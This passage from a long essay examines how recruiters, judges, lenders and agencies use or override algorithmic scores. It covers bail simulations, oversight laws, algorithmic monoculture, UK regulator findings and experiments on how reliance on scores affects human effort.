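| Who decides | $k$ | Yellows among hires | Cost of yellows (months) | Gain from information (months) | Average stay (months) |
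|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | n/a | 0% | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| First manager | 0.2 | 28% | 0.55 | 3.54 | 13.0 |
| Second manager | 0.8 | 46% | 0.91 | 0.69 | 9.8 |

The employer should let the first manager decide and require the second to follow the test. With these figures the break-even point is a $k$ of about 0.75, so a manager can be quite badly biased and still improve on the test. This is partly because the test is crude. It sorts people into two groups and picks at random from the better one. A finer score would be harder to beat. The case for discretion is also weaker when interviews reveal less. If the interview error were three times as large, the break-even point would fall to about 0.45.

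An employer can't observe how biased a manager is, but it can see how often she hires a lower-scoring applicant over a higher-scoring one, and how long her hires stay. Managers make more of these exceptions when they have better information, but also when they are more biased. An unbiased manager makes exceptions only when they improve her hires, so if the managers who make the most exceptions make worse hires, bias or error must be part of the reason. Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who made more exceptions did make worse hires at 15 firms.

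That pattern implies only that $k$ is above zero for managers who often override the test. A ban on overrides is justified only if $k$ is above the break-even point, which is a much stronger claim. Hoffman and colleagues mention intermediate policies, such as limiting the number of exceptions. They also warn that tighter limits could demoralise managers and waste the knowledge of the good ones, and that private information may be worth more in skilled jobs than in the routine service work they studied.

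### A simulation of bail without judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated what would happen if an algorithm made bail decisions. They built the algorithm from New York City cases heard between 2008 and 2013, using only data that judges had at the hearing. Rambachan and Ludwig explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (2024) that judges there base bail decisions on whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, so "crime" in the headline results mainly means missed court dates.

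The difficulty is again selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* sets out a partial solution called contraction, which builds on the comparison of lenient and strict judges described earlier. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar ones. Researchers know what happened to all 90, so they don't have to guess any outcomes. They use the algorithm to pick the ten riskiest of the 90 and treat those ten as detained, which leaves 80 releases, the same number as the strict judge. If 14 of the 90 missed a court date and the algorithm's ten include 6 of them, 8 of the remaining 80 missed one. If 12 of the strict judge's 80 missed one, the algorithm chose whom to detain better than the strict judge did.

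The headline figures depend on guesses about how some people whom judges had detained would have behaved if released, as they would be under the simulated policy. Kleinberg and colleagues based these guesses on released defendants with similar records, and tested how much hidden differences between the two groups could change the answer. In their simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Violent crime fell as well, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

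They also built a model that predicted what a judge would decide and, like Dawes, found that following its predictions worked better than following the judges' own decisions. Judges see things in court that the data leave out, but in these cases their inconsistency seems to have hurt their decisions more than that extra information helped.

Judges' errors can be systematic as well as random. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. Because that is a lower bound, some of the other 80% may make such mistakes too, but the estimate doesn't justify assuming that every judge does.

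The simulation replaces the judges' decisions with the algorithm's. The judges never saw the algorithm's predictions, so the study can't show how they would have used them. A court that offered the score as advice might get most of the simulated gain or none of it, depending on which recommendations its judges rejected.

### What supporters concede

Meehl himself allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday but you learn he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. Meehl worried that people find such exceptions far too often. An organisation can guard against this by listing acceptable grounds for an override in advance, such as a proven error in a credit file, and checking afterwards whether those overrides turned out well.

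A more serious concession is that the score has to predict the right outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that judges may care especially about violent crime or racial inequity, so a judge who seems to predict missed court dates badly may be pursuing another legitimate aim. In hiring, the available data may show only whom past recruiters chose. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, shows in a formal model that software trained on such decisions can remove the recruiters' bias only if the decisions were noisy enough. With too little noise, the software reproduces the bias or makes it worse. If recruiters rejected every applicant from a certain college, the data contain no evidence that any of those applicants could do the job. If recruiters occasionally let one through on a whim, the software can learn from that case.

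Someone accountable also has to set the cut-off. A city could use the same bail algorithm to reduce crime, to jail fewer people, or to do some of each, and the algorithm's predictions don't determine which it should prefer. By this standard, the recruiter with 2,400 applications wasn't following the score when she stopped at the hundredth name, because nobody had chosen that cut-off.

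## The case for overseeing institutions and shared tools instead of single decisions

The choice of tool or cut-off affects every applicant, but a recruiter or judge who reviews one file at a time has no occasion to question it. Some researchers therefore want regulators and the public to examine these choices directly. They argue that reviewers do their job badly, and that tools shared by many organisations could do harm even if every reviewer were excellent.

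### Laws that assume a good reviewer

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, court rulings, manuals and guidance documents on the role people should play when governments use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the GDPR does. Fourteen, including the manuals for several risk scores that US courts use, stress the discretion of the person deciding. The other seven require human input to be "meaningful".

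Green objects that all of these policies assume people can tell a good recommendation from a bad one, which they can't do in most of the research he cites. People accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones, and judges often override advice to release a defendant. Several of the policies recommend explaining the software's output to reviewers, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong output more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Green considers it a deeper problem that an agency usually buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

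Some evidence supports human review of single decisions. Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child protection staff overrode many of a tool's errors. He also thinks better design could help, such as asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the score.

Green also opposes having agencies simply follow the scores, even if people override them badly, because a score can be inaccurate or unfair, or can omit something the decision requires. His second complaint is that a promise of human oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt such tools. In *State v. Loomis*, his example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to show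 a judge a score that must never change a sentence, and that if the score may change one, the court should have looked harder at whether it was good enough.

### Who takes the blame

Oversight rules also affect who answers for mistakes. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The system's reputation is protected because the blame falls on the operator, who may have had little control over what happened.

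One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency pumps, which turned a minor fault into a partial meltdown, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full, and this misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident.

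Green describes something similar in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the officers partly responsible, but he places more of the responsibility on the people who chose and sold the system.

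These failures became public, but most scoring errors never do. A judge can be embarrassed only by what happens after she releases someone, and reviewers who expect to take the blame will probably protect themselves in the same way, by refusing more people. Making one person answerable for each decision could therefore hurt the applicants it was supposed to help.

### An experiment on attention to risk

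A score can also change what a reviewer cares about. Green and Chen (2021) tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* with 2,140 members of the US public recruited online. About half considered whether to detain defendants before trial, and the rest considered whether to refuse people government loans for home improvements. Neither decision should depend on risk alone, because detention takes away people's liberty and the government offers these loans to help people who can't borrow affordably from a bank.

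Within each task, some participants saw a risk score and others didn't. About three-quarters made decisions and the remainder only estimated risks. Green and Chen kept the two jobs separate because asking people to estimate a risk would itself have drawn their attention to it. They took the average estimate for each case as the risk that the deciders perceived, and fitted

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,r,$$

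where $p$ is the probability of detention or refusal and $r$ is the perceived risk in steps of ten percentage points. If a score merely improves people's estimates, it changes $r$ and leaves $a$ and $b$ alone.

In the loan task, $a$ rose from −4.15 to −3.41 while $b$ hardly changed, so participants became more cautious at every level of risk. At a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of refusal was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it. The score lowered the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, which should have led to many more loans. Yet participants refused 23.1% of applicants with the score and 22.1% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Green and Chen estimated by simulation that refusals would have fallen to 14.9% if the score had improved people's estimates without making them more cautious. With the extra caution, the simulated rate was 23.2%.

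In the bail task, $b$ rose from 0.60 to 0.87 and $a$ fell. Participants became more lenient towards defendants they thought low-risk and harsher towards those they thought high-risk. Overall detention fell from 44.5% to 42.1%, but in the simulations, the change in how people weighed risk widened the gap between Black and white defendants' detention rates by 1.9 points.

The participants were members of the public working through 30 files online, not judges or loan officers, and some people would welcome judges who paid more attention to risk. However, a government that wanted more cautious lending could announce and defend that policy, whereas these participants gave risk more weight because they saw a score. They didn't seem to notice the change, since those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't. A supervisor who checked their refusals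 one by one would probably have missed it too, because each refusal could look reasonable on its own.

### Permission before adoption

Green wants a public agency to justify a tool in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. The agency must first show that the use shouldn't be prohibited outright, as he believes police facial recognition should be. It then considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is, which requires open testing for accuracy and fairness.

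| | Trustworthy tool | Untrustworthy tool |
|---|---|---|
| Little need for individual judgement | Software decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, and use the tool only if research shows a benefit |
| Great need for individual judgement | People decide, and use the tool only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If people and software will work together, the agency also needs evidence of how well they do so. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will use the tool. The agency may adopt the tool only if the experiments suggest that decisions improve and that people can oversee it as expected. It must then keep monitoring the tool's use, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. In the loan task above, this kind of test would have shown an agency that better predictions weren't producing more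 loans.

The agency then publishes its report and waits for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 city departments have needed the council's permission to use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could instead publish a proposal, take comments and answer them, as US agencies already do with new regulations.

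### Paperwork at a higher level

An agency writes its own justification for a tool it already wants, and it can do so as mechanically as a recruiter can click "reject". It could test the tool on attentive volunteers with plenty of time, then give it to staff who have half an hour for fifty files. Elish's account of Three Mile Island includes the charge that the plant's managers saw regulations as empty bureaucratic hoops. Green himself calls robust public participation an open challenge, and he warns that an appealing but ineffective rule can convince people that a problem has been solved when it hasn't. New York City's audit law for hiring tools has tested this worry in practice.

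Even so, an outsider can check one published report and repeat its experiment much more easily than she can find out what thousands of reviewers were thinking. This helps only if someone outside the agency has the skill to check and the power to refuse. Green's proposal gives elected bodies that power over public agencies, but private employers and lenders don't answer to a city council.

Refusing or delaying a tool can also do harm. If the New York bail simulation is even roughly right, a city that spends two years reviewing an algorithm will jail people whom the algorithm would have released. Green answers that agencies can reform without buying an algorithm. That is true, but it helps the people in jail only if the city tries another reform.

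### Two firms and one algorithm

Even a thorough review of one agency's tool would miss harms that arise only when several organisations use the same one. Researchers call this shared use algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can make decisions worse on average even when the shared tool does not suddenly fail.

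In the main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas two recruiters make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order. The first hires the top candidate on its list, and the second hires the highest-ranked candidate on its own list who is still available.

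In a simplified example with made-up numbers, only one of three candidates is good. A recruiter ranks the good candidate first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. When either ranks someone else first, the good candidate is equally likely to come second or third, and the other two are equally likely to come first.

If both firms use the algorithm, the first hires the good candidate 60% of the time. The second has to take the algorithm's second choice, who is the good candidate 20% of the time. The chance that one of the firms hires the good candidate is therefore 80%.

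If both firms use recruiters, the first hires the good candidate only 50% of the time. When it fails, the second firm's recruiter, who ranks the candidates independently, puts the good candidate first 50% of the time and second, behind the person the first firm has just hired, another 12.5% of the time. The second firm therefore hires the good candidate in 62.5% of the cases where the first failed. That adds 31.25 percentage points, so the chance that one of the two firms hires the good candidate is 81.25%.

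Since each firm is equally likely to go first, its chances of hiring the good candidate are:

| This firm uses | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| The algorithm | 47.5% | 40.0% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. So both adopt it, and each ends up with a 40% chance, when each would have had 40.6% if both had used recruiters. The total of their chances would be highest, at 85%, if one firm used the algorithm and the other a recruiter, but the firm with the recruiter would want to switch.

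Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is still better on average than the second choice on the same list. This makes a fresh opinion valuable to the firm that hires second. The other is that this firm does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is more likely to have left a good candidate behind. Now take an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival already uses it doesn't mind whether to use it too. Then

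$$U_A + U_{AA} = U_H + U_{AH} < U_H + U_{HH}.$$

$U_A$ and $U_H$ are the expected quality of the first hire, using the algorithm ($A$) or a human recruiter ($H$). Terms with two letters give the expected quality of the second hire, where the first letter is the first firm's method and the second letter is the second firm's. The left side is the firms' total when both use the algorithm, and the right side is their total when both use recruiters. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, both firms strictly prefer it, but both are worse off than if they had both used recruiters. In the example, this happens when the algorithm's accuracy is between about 55.6% and 62.5%. Above about 62.5%, both firms gain from sharing it.

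The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are mostly small. One is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average hire is worth 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm makes no difference, though they also construct cases where it turns an overall gain into a loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models, but leaves open how large the loss is in other models of monoculture. So harm to employers is possible, but it gives regulators only a weak reason to act.

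### Rejected by all three

Applicants have more to lose when employers share a scoring tool. Suppose three employers each reject 40% of the same 1,000 applicants. If they judge independently, all three reject 64 people ($0.4^3$, or 6.4%). If they share one model and cut-off, all three reject the same 400.

Partly correlated models fall somewhere in between. Suppose the three models always agree about a share $c$ of the applicants and judge the others independently, with a 40% rejection rate in both groups. The proportion whom all three reject is

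$$0.4c + 0.064(1-c),$$

and $c$ is also the correlation between any two employers' decisions.

| Correlation ($c$) | Each employer rejects | All three reject | At least one advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 64 | 936 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 148 | 852 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 232 | 768 |
| 0.75 | 400 | 316 | 684 |
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 600 |

If the employers interview everyone they advance, they hold 1,800 interviews in every row. With one shared model, 600 people get three interviews each and the other 400 get none.

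Recruiters who read the same CVs will agree about many of them, though, so independence is not a realistic baseline. If 100 of the applicants lack a licence the job requires, all three employers should reject them. Even if the employers judge everyone else independently and share no tool, all three will reject about 133 of the same people, roughly twice the 64 in the first row. A high rate of rejection by every employer therefore does not prove that a shared tool did anything wrong.

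Overrides make employers' rejections less correlated, even when recruiters choose at random. If each employer's recruiter independently interviews a random tenth of the 400 people whom the shared model rejects, the number with no interview anywhere falls to about 292. The inconsistency that supporters of scores call noise can give an applicant another chance, which a perfectly consistent market would not.

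### Why no employer can see it

Each employer's own records contain the same 1,000 applications and 400 rejections in every row of the table, so an employer cannot use them to tell which row it is in. It could calculate its override rate and its impact ratio perfectly and still not know whether its rejected applicants had interviews elsewhere. A recruiter also cannot tell from a rejected applicant's file that two other companies have just turned the same person down.

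Measuring the overlap requires matching applicants across employers. A vendor may be able to do this for its own clients, as researchers did with the pymetrics data, but it can't see decisions made with a competitor's tool. An applicant rejected by all three employers can't tell from those rejections whether the decisions were linked, because 64 people in 1,000 would be rejected by all three even if the employers decided independently.

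### When arbitrary rejection becomes a wrong

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) consider whether people wrongly excluded in this way have a moral complaint. They begin with a single employer whose software rejects good candidates for reasons unrelated to the job, such as an accidental pattern in its training data. The employer is choosing badly by its own standards, but Creel and Hellman see no general duty to pursue one's aims efficiently. They therefore argue that a foolish rejection does not in itself wrong the applicant. Discrimination does wrong the applicant, and breaking a promise about how the employer would choose may do so too.

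Creel and Hellman's claim conflicts with the fair-treatment argument that even one employer owes an applicant a hearing. Their claim is narrower, and more useful to someone who wants to regulate shared tools but not every odd hiring decision.

When many employers or lenders use the same software, an applicant it rejects can't go elsewhere and may lose access to a whole field of work or to credit. Creel and Hellman argue that an exclusion this broad needs a justification, and that there is none if the tool is arbitrary. If the tool is accurate, the justification is only that it serves the interests of the employers or lenders, which may not be enough when the exclusion is severe. Some philosophers dispute the argument.

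On this view, improving the tool's accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem, and neither does an audit that finds equal results for every protected group, because the same individuals could still be turned down everywhere. Creel and Hellman support breaking up monopolies but doubt this would be enough, because competing vendors often train their models on the same or similar data.

They also propose randomisation. Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. One might reject Alice, a qualified applicant, while another rejects Juan, who is just as qualified. If the software picks one of these models at random for each decision, neither applicant loses every opportunity, and the employer's hires are on average about as good as before. But the employer gains little from this either, because randomisation mainly helps people it would have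 rejected, whom another company may hire. A vendor with many clients could introduce randomisation for all of them at once if they or a regulator gave it a reason to.

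## How much discretion recruiters use

Recruiters seem to use a good deal of discretion over applicants near the top of the list and very little over everyone else. The evidence on how often they override automated scores comes from a regulator's inquiry, some surveys, 22 interviews and a few experiments, each covering a different part of hiring.

### What employers told the UK regulator

The most direct evidence on real hiring is *Recruitment rewired*, which the ICO published on 31 March 2026. More than 30 UK employers spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026, not as part of an audit or investigation. The ICO names no employers or tools, and it did not study what happened to applicants. It saw scoring tools used mainly to hire for posts that attract many applicants and for graduate or early-career posts, where a CV may have little on it.

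Most of the employers thought of their tools as decision support. They generally required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose by hand which candidates went on to the next stage. The ICO still concluded that in many cases this probably fell short of meaningful human involvement.

Human involvement failed mostly for candidates with low scores. One manager glanced at red-rated candidates before rejecting them, and the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers' results or answers. Some managers approved these rejections without considering them, and in some cases nobody intervened. Employers could not consistently show what they had done to stop managers relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications.

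*Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), a news release the ICO issued with the report, is a little more specific than "many employers". The ICO wrote to 16 organisations that were probably using automated decisions about candidates, and they committed to acting on its recommendations. If all 16 were among the employers it had talked to, they would make up about half of that group. But those employers volunteered and may differ from others, so this share can't be used as a national estimate.

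The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% said they fully automated their rejections. The true share may well be higher, since employers who wrongly believe their managers make the decisions would presumably have answered no.

### Filters that act before anyone reads

Employers in the ICO's inquiry rejected some applicants before scoring them, using yes-or-no "kill questions" to screen out people without the right to work in the UK or a required qualification. The regulator treats these questions as fixed rules, not decisions. By that reasoning, an employer that requires a degree and rejects everyone without one has made no automated decision about them, even though its recruiters have no discretion over those applicants.

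An older survey suggests that employers know such filters remove good candidates. Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the US, the UK and Germany for *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. Over 90% of employers used recruiting software to filter or rank candidates at the first stage. Most excluded people for certain reasons, such as a gap in full-time employment, whatever else was on their CVs. For high-skilled jobs, 88% agreed that the process removed qualified candidates because they did not match the exact criteria in the job description, and 94% agreed for middle-skilled jobs.

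These percentages count employers, not applicants, so an employer that had lost three good candidates could give the same answer as one that had lost three thousand. The report also became known for its estimate that the US had more than 27 million "hidden workers", a figure that many people misread. ERE's *Are Evil ATS Robots Secretly Eating People's Resumes?*, an article in the recruiting trade press, objected to headlines claiming that software was mistakenly rejecting millions of people. Fuller and colleagues used the term for people who could work, or work more, and whom employers overlooked. Some of them had stopped looking for a job, so no software was rejecting them.

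IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren’t filtering out good IT candidates* reports on a 2026 survey by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software. Only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't rejecting qualified candidates. This figure also reflects opinion, and most recruiters could hardly form a better-informed one without reading the rejected applications.

### Feeling in control

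A recruiter can make every final choice herself and still have less influence than she thinks if software has shaped her options. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals between September and December 2025 about generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that write text). The recruiters overwhelmingly felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions, and one said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?"

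Their descriptions of the work give a different impression. In one team, software transcribes a conversation with the hiring manager, identifies the themes, and drafts interview questions and a rubric for assessing candidates. Other recruiters use ChatGPT to write searches for candidates or to estimate how closely a CV matches the job description. After an interview, a tool summarises the candidate's answers for the hiring manager. Surati and colleagues call the software an "invisible architect" because each task seems minor, but together they determine what the recruiter sees and how she judges it.

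A hiring manager can disagree with a summary, but she can't weigh an answer that it leaves out. She could find the answer in the transcript, but one recruiter said people very rarely go back and look. Another team ranked candidates using an AI-written rubric that included an item that should not have been there. Nobody had noticed the item because it was about seventh on the list.

An override rate can't measure this kind of influence. A rubric doesn't recommend candidates, so there is no recommendation to override, and the records will show a manager who conscientiously applies a bad rubric as having made her own decision. Surati and colleagues make a similar point about laws on solely automated decisions, which apply to the final decision and may not account for how much software shaped earlier choices.

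Some of the recruiters had also given up choices they believed were theirs. One said she could "almost blindly" forward the 15% of applicants an AI agent approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible and the agent did only what she told it to. Another saw no need to double-check the applicants her tool filtered out.

In some respects, recruiters relied on their own judgement more than before. Applicants now use AI to fit their CVs to job descriptions, and several recruiters treated a perfect match as a warning sign. Some had gone back to gut instinct and "vibe checks". A recruiter who distrusts a perfect match may well reject someone the software recommended, but this doesn't help the applicants the software filtered out.

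The researchers messaged 560 people to find 19 of their 22 participants, and looked only for people who used generative AI. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how recruiters can lose control without noticing, but not of how often it happens.

### An experiment with better and worse tools

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether recruiters try less hard when their software is better. He began with a model of why they might. A candidate is suitable with probability $p$, and software gives the candidate a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The parameter $a$ measures the software's precision, starting at 1 for a useless tool. A recruiter who sees the score should believe that the candidate is suitable with probability

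$$P = \frac{s^{a-1}\,p}{s^{a-1}\,p + (1-s)^{a-1}(1-p)}.$$

She can accept the likelier answer or check the file herself. In the model, checking always reveals the truth, but the effort lowers her payoff by $C$, where a correct decision is worth 1. She therefore checks only when $P$ is between $C$ and $1-C$. A more precise tool moves $P$ towards 0 or 1, so she checks fewer files and misses the tool's errors in the others.

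If half the candidates are suitable and $C$ is 0.1, the model gives these results:

| Tool's accuracy alone | Files the recruiter checks | Accuracy of recruiter and tool |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 98.4% |
| 97% | 10% | 99.3% |

Improving the tool from 75% to 85% makes the final decisions slightly worse, but a much better tool improves them again. The result depends on the assumption that a recruiter who reads a file carefully is always right.

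For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters, mostly in the US, for an hour each at their usual rates, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job, only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave each recruiter either no tool or a tool that was nearly perfect, about 85% accurate or about 75% accurate, and told those with a tool how accurate it was.

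The recruiters practiced on the first 12 applications, with feedback after each. The results below cover the other 32 applications and include only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. They are adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

| Tool | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 20 | 72% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 | 75% |
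| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Nearly perfect | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about ten seconds longer on each application than the others. Those with the 85% tool spent about as long as those with no tool, so the better tool did not make recruiters less careful. The worse tool seems to have made its users more careful, though they did not open significantly more sections of each application.

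It is doubtful whether the extra time improved their decisions. The gap between 75% and 74% correct could easily be chance ($p$ of about 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also counts the recruiters' confidence, those with the worse tool did better by a margin on the edge of statistical significance ($p$ of 0.05 to 0.06).

The experiment has become well known, and the HBS AI Institute, part of Harvard Business School, counts it among its foundational research. Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with the 85% tool did slightly better than those without a tool, by a margin that chance could explain. Some accounts wrongly report that the better tool did harm. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular book's claim that recruiters with high-quality AI make worse decisions than recruiters with none.

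Recruiters with the 85% accurate tool overrode about a quarter of its recommendations. They must have reversed more right answers than wrong ones, because they ended up more than ten points less accurate than the tool alone. Those with the nearly perfect tool overrode 15% of its recommendations and were almost always wrong to do so. Experience did not help. The nearly perfect tool raised accuracy by 17 points among less experienced recruiters and by 11 points among more experienced ones.

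These recruiters saw one application at a time, had to choose yes or no for each, and got a bonus for being right. Managers working from a ranked list don't have to decide on every application. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how recruiters treat a recommendation once they have opened an application than of how many applications they open.

### Short lists and long ones

People may look further down a list when it is short. In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) had online participants shortlist one or three candidates from lists of 10 or 20. They also interviewed 12 professional recruiters, who were asked to think aloud as they chose. Making two groups equally visible in the ranking did not necessarily lead to equal shortlisting. The task design and the details in candidates' profiles also affected shortlisting, which suggests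 that participants did not simply pick the first names they saw.

Fabris and colleagues tested lists of at most 20 profiles, and they point out that corporate postings often attract more than 200 applications. A recruiter can spend a minute on each of 20 profiles, so her discretion over a list of that length is a poor guide to what happens to the 1,500th applicant for a popular post.

### What vendors mean by control

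Vendors can answer concerns about automated rejection by saying that their customers keep full control. In 2024, the ICO noted that many developers of recruitment tools did not design or market them to make decisions, but it warned that employers could use the scores that way anyway. Its later inquiry suggests that employers do use the scores to make decisions.

A vendor's claim of full control and the ICO's finding can both be true of the same tool, because the claim describes what the software allows, while the ICO looked at what managers did. The software may let the customer set the weights and the cut-off, and may let a recruiter open any rejected file.

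Control is also less useful to a customer who doesn't know how the tool works. Staff at Barcelona's public employment agency have a lot of discretion. According to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of the agency, they interpret what an employer wants, choose the search criteria, review the resulting profiles and draw up the shortlist. But the vendor, TalentClue, did not tell the agency or the auditors how its platform matches and ranks candidates, so staff can choose freely among the profiles near the top without knowing why those profiles are there.

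### What determines how much discretion is left

How much discretion recruiters use probably depends most on the number of applications. One company in the ICO's report receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate posts. Reading them all at two minutes each would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. At the roughly 20 seconds that Dell'Acqua's recruiters took, it would still take 56 hours. The law firm DLA Piper thinks it is difficult for organisations with many applicants to review every candidate properly, and expects many of these organisations to accept that they are making automated decisions and apply the safeguards.

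Recruiters could have more time to review applicants if employers valued that work. Fuller and colleagues complain that companies reward recruiting departments for keeping costs down, when they could also consider how long new hires take to become productive and how many leave. A recruiter judged only on cost per hire has little reason to spend a day looking for good candidates among rejected applicants. She may also lose the habit of reading CVs. One chief executive told Surati and colleagues that she wasn't going to read CVs by hand because it was like reading a book.

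The interface determines how much work each choice takes. If a manager has to select the candidates who will advance, she can reject someone by doing nothing, but to advance a low scorer she must scroll down, open the file, read it and select the candidate. This default could partly explain the difference between the managers in the ICO's inquiry, who seldom looked at low scorers, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who had to answer yes or no each time and overrode between 15% and 47% of recommendations.

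Zhao and Wei recommend keeping fixed requirements, such as work authorisation, separate from the score. A recruiter could then see which requirement an applicant failed, the source of the information and the policy on overrides. They also favour software that makes a recommendation only when the evidence clearly separates the candidates. Otherwise, the software would ask for a missing fact, show a tie or leave the choice to a person. This would direct recruiters' limited time to the files where their reading is most likely to change the outcome.

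Employers also decide which decisions recruiters and managers must justify. If a manager must write a reason for advancing a red-rated candidate but not for rejecting one, she will probably agree with the software more often. Requiring a reason in both cases would remove that incentive but add much more writing. Surati and colleagues, like Green, suggest that recruiters explain their own reasoning before they see the software's output. Pressure from management may work against this. At one recruiter's company, using AI to be more productive was about to become a corporate goal for every department, and at such a company frequent overrides could look like a failure to adapt.

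### Records that would settle the question

Hiring software could record most of the missing evidence. Suppose two employers each receive 1,000 applications. Each employer's tool recommends advancing 200 people, and each employer advances 180.

| | First employer | Second employer |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time on an advanced applicant's file | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Typical time on a rejected applicant's file | 0 seconds | 50 seconds |
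| Rejected applicants' files opened | 20 of 820 (2%) | 820 of 820 (100%) |
| "Advance" overridden | 20 of 200 (10%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| "Reject" overridden | 0 of 800 (0%) | 30 of 800 (4%) |

Both employers could truthfully tell a regulator that a manager selects every successful candidate and sometimes disagrees with the score. Only from the logs could the regulator learn that the first employer never opened the files of the 800 people its tool recommended rejecting. If the employer had opened all 800 files and still advanced no one, the tool might have been right about those candidates.

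Logs also show only how long a file was open, not whether anyone was thinking about it, and a manager who knows that her employer counts opened files can click through them without reading. An employer could test whether managers are exercising judgment by adding a few strong applications with artificially low scores and counting how many the managers select anyway.

Some companies already keep records of this kind. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) used logs from Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company, whose recruiters viewed an average of 106 CVs per job, clicked on 24 and contacted 23 people. Those recruiters were searching for candidates to approach, so the logs contain no rejected applications. The ICO could ask the 16 organisations that promised it improvements how many of their rejected applicants' files anyone opened.

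## How much discretion lenders and public agencies use

Lenders and public agencies often require staff to record when they depart from a score, so the discretion of these staff is easier to measure than that of recruiters. In consumer lending, discretion mostly affects applicants near the cut-off. When deciding whether to detain people, officials at some agencies reject lenient score-based recommendations far more often than harsh ones.

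### Lending

Many lenders let software approve the strongest applicants and refuse the weakest, and send the rest to an underwriter, an employee who reads the file and decides. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications. Software approves the top 5,000 and refuses the bottom 3,500. Underwriters read the other 1,500, of which 800 score above the lender's official cut-off and 700 below it. They refuse 120 of the 800 (high-side overrides) and approve 70 of the 700 (low-side overrides).

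| Side of the cut-off | Applications | Overrides | Share of all applications on that side | Share of those an underwriter read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above | 5,800 | 120 refused | 2.1% | 15% |
| Below | 4,200 | 70 approved | 1.7% | 10% |

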